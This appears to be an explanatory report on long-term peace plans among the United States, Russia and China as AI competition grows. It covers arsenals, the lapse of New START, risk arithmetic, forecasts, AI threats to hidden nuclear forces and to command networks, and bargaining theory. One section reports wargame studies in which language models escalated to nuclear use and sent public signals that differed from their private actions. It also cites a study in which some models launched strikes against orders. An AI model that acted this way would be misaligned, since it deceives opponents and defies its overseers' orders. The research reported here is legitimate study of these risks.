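# Long-term peace plans between the major nuclear powers in an age of AI competition

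## What is a long-term peace plan, and why plan for decades?

A long-term peace plan is a proposal for commitments among rival powers that are intended to last decades and make war between them less likely. The main rivals are the United States, Russia and China, which compete in nuclear weapons and, increasingly, in artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, scholars, scientists and private citizens have all proposed such plans, which range from a cap on a single class of missile to new rules for all states. A summit text such as the Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026 counts as a long-term plan only to the extent that it commits the parties to something that outlasts the leaders who issued it.

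Any such plan has to coexist with deterrence, which the nuclear powers already rely on. Under deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects the other's retaliation to do it more harm than the attack would do it good. That expectation depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks help provide this capability because they are hard to find and destroy in a first strike. A state that doubts its second-strike capability has reason to build more weapons, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses the ones it has. AI may deepen that doubt by making hidden forces easier to find.

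Governments can make deterrence less dangerous mainly through arms control and risk reduction. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. Risk reduction means measures such as hotlines and launch notices, which lower the chance of accidental war without limiting arsenals. A hotline can stop a leader from mistaking a research rocket for an attack, but it doesn't prevent a deliberate attack.

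### Four things a plan can bind

Plans differ most in what they try to bind, and behind each choice lies a view of where the danger comes from.

Some plans limit nuclear forces by capping warheads, missiles or bombers, or by keeping certain weapons out of certain places. Their supporters think the weapons are dangerous in themselves, because a large and accurate arsenal on one side makes the other fear it couldn't retaliate after an attack. Missile silos and bombers are also big, few and visible from space, which makes them easier to count than most things states might promise to limit.

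Plans that bind AI development restrict how far or how fast states and companies may advance the technology, for instance by limiting compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. They respond to the worry that a sudden lead in AI could upset the military balance before the other side can respond. Software is much easier to copy and hide than a missile, and negotiators have no long record of software treaties to learn from.

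Other plans try to settle the political disputes, such as the status of Taiwan or the terms for ending the fighting in Ukraine. Britain and France each have the weapons to destroy the other's cities, but neither worries about it because they have nothing left to fight about. On this view, a warhead limit between enemies leaves the underlying disputes unresolved.

The most ambitious plans set rules for the whole international order. They establish who may use force, who decides whether a state has broken the rules, and what happens if it has. The United Nations Charter of 1945 is the existing example. It forbids states to use force against each other's territory and lets the Security Council act against offenders. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such action, so the Charter constrains the largest nuclear powers least.

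Real proposals often mix these elements, but it helps to consider them separately, because success in limiting missiles is weak evidence that anyone could limit AI or settle the dispute over Taiwan.

### The arsenals, and the treaty that capped them

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in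 a year.

| State | Warheads in the military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| France, United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together | about 1,000 |

Kristensen and Korda give the Russian and Chinese figures directly. The other two rows are calculated by subtraction, using their estimate that Russia and the United States hold around 83% of the usable stockpile. None of these numbers is exact. The commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026. The same two researchers also compile estimates for the Federation of American Scientists (2026), which gives 3,912 deployed warheads worldwide, while the SIPRI chapter gives 4,012.

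The growth of China's arsenal affects future plans more than that of any other country's. The arsenal rose from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to keep growing over the coming decade. They think China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States by about 2030, though still far fewer warheads. A common projection is that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* repeats this figure without showing how it was derived. To reach that number, China would have to add between 75 and 95 warheads a year, about four times the pace of 2025. That is possible if it starts filling its new silos, but the growth in 2025 is not enough by itself to suggest that it will happen.

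Until this year, one treaty, New START, limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, and China was never a party. It expired on 5 February 2026, after fifteen years in force, and nothing replaced it. As Kristensen and Korda point out, its expiry also ended a source of official data declared by the two governments, so outside estimates now have less evidence behind them.

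Russia has said that it will keep to the central limits in the near term, according to a May 2026 table of its forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Bulletin estimates that Russia's heavy SS-18 missiles carry only five warheads each to stay under the treaty's ceiling, which implies that Russia could exceed the limits by adding warheads to missiles it already has.

### Why the horizon matters

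Fifteen years is a respectable life for an arms treaty. It is short next to the period over which nuclear weapons are likely to exist, and small risks add up over such a period. If the chance of nuclear war in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one nuclear war is whatever remains:

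P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. With a yearly risk of 0.2%, it is about 9.5%. Over New START's fifteen years, the same two rates give 14% and 3%, and over a century, 63% and 18%. Most governments would accept such yearly risks for one term of office, but the risks are hard to defend if they are permanent.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. Neither assumption is realistic, and dropping them changes the answer.

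Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and then falls by a twentieth of its value each year. The total risk over fifty years drops to about 17%, and it never passes roughly 18% over any period. If the yearly risk stays constant instead, the total eventually approaches 100%, and a lower yearly risk only makes this take longer. So a plan meant to work indefinitely must keep reducing the yearly risk.

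Or suppose that the danger comes in bursts, with a 0.1% risk in each of 49 years and a 10% risk in one crisis year. The total risk over the 50 years is about 14%, most of it from the crisis year. An agreement that covered the other 49 years but lapsed just before the crisis would have missed most of the danger. That is a reason to care about how agreements end as well as what they limit.

Independence also fails because nobody knows the true yearly risk, and each year without a nuclear war is a small piece of evidence about it. Someone who in 1945 thought a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.2% equally likely should, after eighty years without a nuclear war, lower the probability of the 1% risk from a half to about a third. The shift is no larger because eighty such years are quite likely under either rate.

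### What the record of past wars can tell

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion about war in general. Scholars call the period since 1945, which has had few large wars between states, the "long peace". In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether it reflects a real change in how wars come about or is a lull that would occur now and then even if nothing had changed.

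His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. This slowdown could be chance rather than progress, because war sizes follow a power law, in which most wars are small and a very few are enormous, and long quiet stretches occur by chance in such data.

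To see how often chance alone would produce a peace like the postwar one, Clauset kept the starting year of every war, gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record, and repeated the exercise many times. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), a later chapter restating the analysis, reports that about 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. Clauset then ran the simulation forward and found that the postwar pattern would have to continue for at least another 100 to 140 years before chance became a poor explanation, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if there were no large wars after 2003, that period would be only a few decades shorter.

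The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century, or a little under 0.6% a year. This figure should not be used directly to calculate the risk of nuclear war, because it concerns battle deaths in wars of every kind, and the record contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

Clauset says his result rules out a dramatic change after 1945, but not a smaller one. His test uses only the dates and sizes of wars, and in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* he allows that a model that also included who fought, where and why might need fewer than 100 years.

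*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) estimates the date of change from the data instead of fixing it in advance, and it models the full range of battle deaths, where earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars. It finds the series less stable over time than earlier studies had claimed, with 1950 as the most likely date of a change for the better. This finding is closer to Clauset's than it sounds. Clauset assumes no change and finds too little evidence to abandon that assumption, while Nygård and colleagues allow for a change and estimate its most probable date.

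Researchers also disagree about whether to divide battle deaths by world population. Doing so makes the decline look much stronger, because population has grown so fast. Clauset objects that this assumes every extra person anywhere adds equally to every war, so that population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. His objection is right if the aim is to understand what produces wars, but dividing by population makes sense for estimating an individual's chance of dying in one. Neither measure shows what caused the long peace, so planners cannot use them to decide whether to credit deterrence, treaties, trade or the United Nations.

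### What forecasters expect by 2045

History gives no usable rate for nuclear war, so some researchers have asked people to estimate one. The largest such effort is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute with the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and August 2024, the researchers surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

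The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%. Spread evenly over the period, the experts' figure comes to about 0.25% a year, or between 11% and 12% over fifty years. The superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.05% a year, or a little over 2% over fifty years. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 18.5%. Earlier surveys differ even more. Williams and colleagues convert the answers of 79 security experts in 2005 into a yearly risk of 2.2%, and those of 12 experts in 2022 into about 0.11%. Over fifty years, those rates imply risks of 67% and 5%. Some difference is expected, because the 2005 group was predicting any nuclear attack and the 2022 group the loss of a tenth of humanity.

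The participants also judged six policies. They had to consider only the effects of each policy itself, ignoring the possibility that its adoption might be a sign of better relations.

| Policy | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption (experts / superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% / 10% |
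| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause an accidental launch | 20% | 10% | 15% / 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, with a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% / 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% / 4% |
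| Treaty ending production of material for warheads | 9% | 3% | 5% / 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | no estimate |

Risk reduction ranks above the two arms control treaties on both effect and feasibility. None of the six policies would cap deployed warheads, so the table provides little evidence for or against a successor to New START. A 25% cut in a 5% risk is also a modest gain, and the median expert thought all six policies together would remove about two percentage points.

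Political conflict moved the forecasts far more. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the median participant's estimate of catastrophe. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to which the median expert gave a 25% chance before 2030, would multiply that expert's estimate by 2.3. Summits between adversaries did not change the median forecast. These answers describe what participants would infer from such events, which is weaker than claiming that the events would cause the change in risk, but they do favor plans that deal with the disputes or at least keep them from turning violent. A bargain among three powers would also not cover all of the danger. The experts thought Russia and NATO the most likely source of a catastrophe, but they spread the danger fairly evenly across China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and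 Israel and Iran.

These forecasts call for caution. Most of the evidence that good forecasters beat chance comes from questions that resolve within six months, and this one covers two decades. Few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so Chinese and Russian thinking is thinly represented, although the study is partly about Chinese and Russian decisions. The forecasts are also becoming dated, because the 2024 participants made them while New START was still in force. Many of those who gave the higher figures already cited the weakening of arms control as a reason. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), which announces a seminar on an article about a similar two-part survey, gives the same medians of 5% and 1%.

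## How does AI change the danger of war between nuclear powers?

The experts in the forecasting survey saw a joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems as one way to lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. But AI could also lead to nuclear war in ways that don't involve its use in command systems. It could help a state find its rival's hidden weapons or break into the networks that carry the rival's launch orders. And if one side expects the other to gain a decisive lead in AI, it may be tempted to attack before that happens.

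### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and the main obstacle to such an attack is hidden forces. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could threaten this protection. An attack that disarmed the opponent could start and end a war between great powers within hours, leaving the victim at the attacker's mercy.

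Missiles on trucks are the easier target. Russia and China move some of their launchers between hiding places, often at night or under cloud. In an interview recorded in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained how AI might help find them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Engineers could train software to recognize launchers, partly from pictures of military parades, and use it to search the backlog. An attacker wouldn't need a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. It would need fewer warheads if the software narrowed that area.

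A mobile launcher that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after its last sighting is somewhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers. If the attacker could keep watching and redirect its warhead until five minutes before impact, the circle would shrink to about 35 square kilometers. These figures are illustrative, and real roads and terrain would narrow both areas.

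The same formula helps the defender, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Winter-Levy therefore counts faster driving among the cheap countermeasures. Lalwani adds decoy vehicles and netting over roads, drawing on work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, although that might look like the start of a larger war.

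Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound, but modern submarines are very quiet and the ocean is growing noisier. An attacker might use AI to combine faint clues from sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and wakes visible to satellite radar. Underwater drones could cover some of the areas that other sensors miss.

The main reason to doubt that AI will make missile submarines easy to find is physical. Software can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have short endurance. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable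 means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

### Cyber attacks on nuclear command and control

An attacker that can't find all of its enemy's nuclear weapons might try to block the order to fire them. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and order the response. The American version has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command posts.

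AI could help an intruder find flaws in the software of nuclear command-and-control systems and hide in their networks until an attack began. The intruder would then blind the warning sensors or interrupt orders to the nuclear forces. Even a delay could help, because it would give the attacker more time to hunt for the submarines and trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control, and also the hardest to assess. Defenders will use AI too, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many flaws remain.

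Such an attack might not work, for several reasons. States use redundant networks with different software, and parts of these networks may not be digital. The intruder would probably need to stay inside them for a long time, at constant risk of discovery. It also couldn't test its malware on the real target, because the test might look like the start of a war. And silencing the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

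Even a failed intrusion could be dangerous. A government that finds foreign code in its warning network can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and during a crisis it has reason to assume an attack.

### Would the ability to retaliate survive?

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, which is much harder than finding any one of them. Suppose a state has 300 weapons and its rival has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three survive. At 99.9% per weapon, the chance of complete success rises to about 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one weapon survives for retaliation. In reality the outcomes would be linked, because all the weapons on a submarine survive or sink together, and a single good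 deception could hide a whole group of launchers.

The attacker also can't rehearse the strike, so it can't know in advance whether its true figure is 99% or 99.9%. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust that no decoy had fooled the system, and would risk the destruction of American cities if that were wrong. Edward Geist of the research organization RAND has argued that AI could improve deception as well as detection. For these reasons, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear powers to keep the ability to retaliate, at least while AI advances gradually.

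The first of two serious replies is that a strike may not need to be perfect. Most academic theorists hold that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would do unbearable damage, so destroying the rest gains an attacker little. But American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Rodriguez gave her guests the example of an attacker that could destroy 295 of 300 missiles. Better sensors won't settle how much damage is unacceptable, because that is a political judgment.

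Missile defense strengthens this reply. Interceptors would probably fail against hundreds of missiles, because the attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. But a nearly successful first strike would leave only a handful of missiles to intercept. An imperfect first strike and an imperfect missile defense could therefore look adequate together, though the victim might still have other ways to deliver warheads, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo.

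The other reply is that countermeasures protect a state only if it adopts them in time. Winter-Levy points out that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy had periods when it was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet side was slow to adapt, though it never came close to being able to destroy all of them. A state would notice if a rival filled the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice if the rival applied better software to data it already collects. Both guests accept that the nuclear balance could change if AI went from below human level to far above it within months, although armies would still need time to test and adopt the new tools.

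Present evidence better supports the view that nuclear forces can survive a first strike, because that view rests on known physics and on countermeasures that states can already build. The case is weaker for China than for the United States. The policy brief *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group, 2025) singles out China as the country most exposed to better surveillance, because its deterrent relies on mobile launchers.

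To protect their forces, states may build more warheads, drive their launchers faster, transmit fewer signals or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each step makes a disarming strike harder but an accident or arms race more likely. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that new technologies create incentives to strike first, but that rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance.

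### Warning, advice and the time to decide

AI can also raise the danger of war when nobody intends to attack. Software that combines satellite and radar readings could mistakenly indicate a likely launch. If officers trust that assessment and pass it to a leader, who may have only minutes to respond, the leader may retaliate against an attack that never happened.

Even very good attack-warning software would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a million. Suppose also that the software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Over a million days it would raise one true alarm and ten false ones, so each alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. In a crisis a real attack becomes more likely, but so does unusual military activity that the software might mistake for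 one.

Engineers can't check an AI early-warning system against real cases, since there has been no nuclear war since 1945. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group warn that models trained on invented data may behave unpredictably when reality differs. In Foreign Affairs, Dumbacher warns that language models could also produce false patterns or facts, known as "hallucinations", and argues that humans should stay in control of early warning until engineers can prevent such errors.

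It is unclear whether AI will give leaders more or less time to decide. Faster analysis could give a leader more minutes to think, but if both sides use those minutes to act sooner, neither gains an advantage and both leave more of the judgment to machines. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who writes for the Arms Control Association, expects AI-enabled warfare to shorten the time for human judgment. He fears that commanders under pressure will receive machine-written lists of options that leave out more creative ways to end a crisis. He also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own.

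Pledges to keep a human in control of the launch decision offer limited protection, because AI may have shaped everything that person knows about the situation. The separation between nuclear and conventional systems is also becoming less clear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US plan to connect the command networks of all its armed services, with AI helping to interpret incoming data. One of the plan's five priorities is to include nuclear command and control. A tool the military bought for conventional war could then influence a nuclear decision without anyone having approved it for that use.

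The main reason to doubt this danger is that human analysts also misread data, and warning systems gave false alarms long before modern AI. A second program that used different methods and data could catch errors that people miss. Whether AI makes warning safer depends on how each state tests and uses it, and states keep that secret.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Simulations by Kenneth Payne of King's College London provide some evidence on how AI might advise a leader. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

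Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match, and neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The model that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns, while twelve had an explicit deadline.

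At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. (The university's press release, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes.) In 76% of games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of its games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
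|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row needs careful reading because it doesn't only reflect deliberate choices. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 never chose it but had lesser nuclear actions turned into all-out war twice by the accident rule. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

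GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

These results don't measure what governments would do. The scoring rewarded whichever side escalated further. A strike that pushed the territorial balance past the winning margin also ended the game before the victim had another turn, which could prevent the retaliation that deterrence depends on. The models had no cities or families to lose. They received descriptions of their leaders' personalities, one of which was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No humans played the same game for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21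 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

Other experiments had similar results. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five of the tested models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of twelve newer models launched nuclear strikes against orders. Tests without time pressure may be misleading, because a model that recommends restraint in them may recommend something else when the scenario says time is running out, as it probably would be in a real crisis.

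### When one side expects to fall behind

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be less favorable to it later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could tempt states to start such a war.

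Whether the side falling behind in AI decides to attack depends on several beliefs. Its leaders must expect the rival to gain a large lead and use it against something vital, such as their territory or their hold on power. They must also think that bombing or sabotage would stop the rival's program or delay it for a long time, and that the likely retaliation would be less bad than the future they fear. If they doubt any of these points, the case for attacking weakens.

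Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as the technology. Drawing on the same research, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to consider a preventive attack, explaining the technology to them could itself raise the risk. He doesn't claim that keeping them ignorant would be better. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of related work, uncertainty may make pressure for early action especially strong, or it may discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

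The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons and had reason to expect that the Soviet Union would get them too. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public wouldn't tolerate such a strike and to their wish to avoid another war. He also notes that leaders know what nuclear war would look like, whereas the consequences of losing an AI race are much vaguer. In every one of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, by contrast, the models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. But some of the models were repeating their instructions, which included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

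Sabotage seems more likely than open war, because a cyber attack on a data center costs less and is easier to deny. Some proposals would even use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. But sabotage could still lead to war if the victim retaliated or mistook it for the first stage of a larger attack.

The danger of war depends closely on whether states could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities has less to fear from the rival's progress in AI, and less reason to stop it by force. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. If it mainly spread them, an agreement among three powers would cover less of the problem.

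### Which dangers could an agreement reduce?

States can bargain over what they do to one another, but they have much less to offer each other on dangers that come from their own mistakes or from knowledge that is already widespread.

| Danger | What states could agree | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of hidden forces | Keep submarine-hunting forces out of agreed patrol areas | Better analysis of satellite data that states already collect |
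| Cyber attacks on command networks | Ban intrusions into nuclear command systems and crisis hotlines | Software flaws, and attacks by outsiders |
| Faulty warning or advice | Set up a channel for reporting malfunctions; allow more time before launch | The faults themselves, and staff who trust the software too much |
| Fear of a rival's lead in AI | Share information about AI development or limit it | Suspicion of secret programs |

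The limits of a treaty are clearest when a state's own warning software is faulty. The state already has a strong reason to fix it and can do so without a treaty. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group accordingly list several measures for each government to take at home, such as regular audits and backup programs trained on different data. A rival could hardly inspect the software without learning secrets that would help it attack. Joint testing standards might improve engineering in general, but they wouldn't show that a particular classified system works.

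An agreement could still make a false alarm less likely to end in war, as hotlines and launch notices are meant to do. Kimball would go further and have the nuclear powers discuss automatic "firebreaks", built into command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. He also wants regular reports on military uses of AI, independent audits, and a move away from plans that require rapid retaliation. Without those plans, officers could have more time to compare an alarm with other evidence, or to wait and see whether any warheads arrived.

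A government will only agree to delay retaliation if it expects its forces to survive a first strike. If China thinks American software can find its launchers, it will see a promise to wait as inviting an attack. China would probably not make that promise unless the United States limited its search for the launchers or China protected them better.

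## Why do rivals fail to make or keep agreements that would benefit both?

Rivals could fail to make or keep a promise to delay retaliation even if it would make both safer. Political scientists have studied such failures mostly through war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals who could foresee its result would both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rivals sometimes fight instead.

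### The deals that beat war

In Fearon's simplest example, two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose state A would win a war over a prize worth 1 with probability *p*, and the war would harm A by an amount *a* and its rival B by an amount *b*. A should accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B should accept any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Fearon calls the gap between these points the bargaining range. It is *a* + *b* wide, so the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides should prefer to fighting. By this logic, nuclear war should be the easiest kind of war to avoid through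 bargaining.

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that rivals could still avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to hand over the prize.

Fearon concludes that rational leaders fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides mainly because they hide what they know or can't guarantee that they will keep their promises. His example of the first problem is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. When two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to well over 100%, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Japan knew more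 than Russia did about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and Japan might have had to reveal how it planned to win to prove it.

States with secret AI tools would face the same difficulty. If the United States had software that could find Chinese missile launchers, demonstrating it might strengthen the US position in negotiations, but it would also show China what to hide.

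Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims and therefore more willing to fight.

### When power is shifting

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would benefit both sides, but one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that. Fearon and Powell both use commitment problems to explain preventive war.

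In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods and value the two prizes equally. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes. One state is in decline and would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7, but a war in the second with probability only 0.2.

War now gives the declining state 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. To prevent war, the rising state can offer at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will be stronger and, on Fearon's assumption, will set the terms. It will offer no more than the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The declining state therefore attacks, because peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to it.

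| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Best peace without a binding agreement | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| A binding split | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Both states would prefer the binding split to war. But to deliver it, the rising state would have to give up the first prize and then 0.4 of the second, even though by then it could get away with giving 0.1. Both states can see this in advance, so the declining state can't rely on the promise, even though neither has misjudged the other. As Fearon stresses, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

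The result depends on who sets the later terms. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. It could then keep 0.3 of the second prize, because the rising state would get only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting. Peace would be worth 1.3 to the declining state, the same as war. If its chance of winning later fell slightly further, to 0.1, it would attack in this version too.

Powell finds that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace would be worth up to 1.4 to it even if the rising state dictated terms, and it would have no reason to attack. The speed of a shift matters as well as its total size, so a lead in AI that opened within months would be much harder to bargain over than one that took decades.

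A rising state can reduce the danger by limiting its own gains. Fearon cites the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI leader might similarly share technology or limit its compute. But a concession can make matters worse if it is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because Finnish leaders expected him to use the advantage to demand more. The Soviet Union went to war with Finland that winter. Advanced chips could pose the same problem, because the state that receives them may be able to demand more later.

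### Repeated dealings and slow detection

Two states may keep an agreement that no court can enforce, because each expects to need the other's cooperation again. Economists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, both states choose whether to comply with the agreement or cheat. If both comply, each gets 3 points. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets the lowest score of all. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single period, a state scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does. When the game repeats, each state can threaten to stop complying for good if it catches the other cheating.

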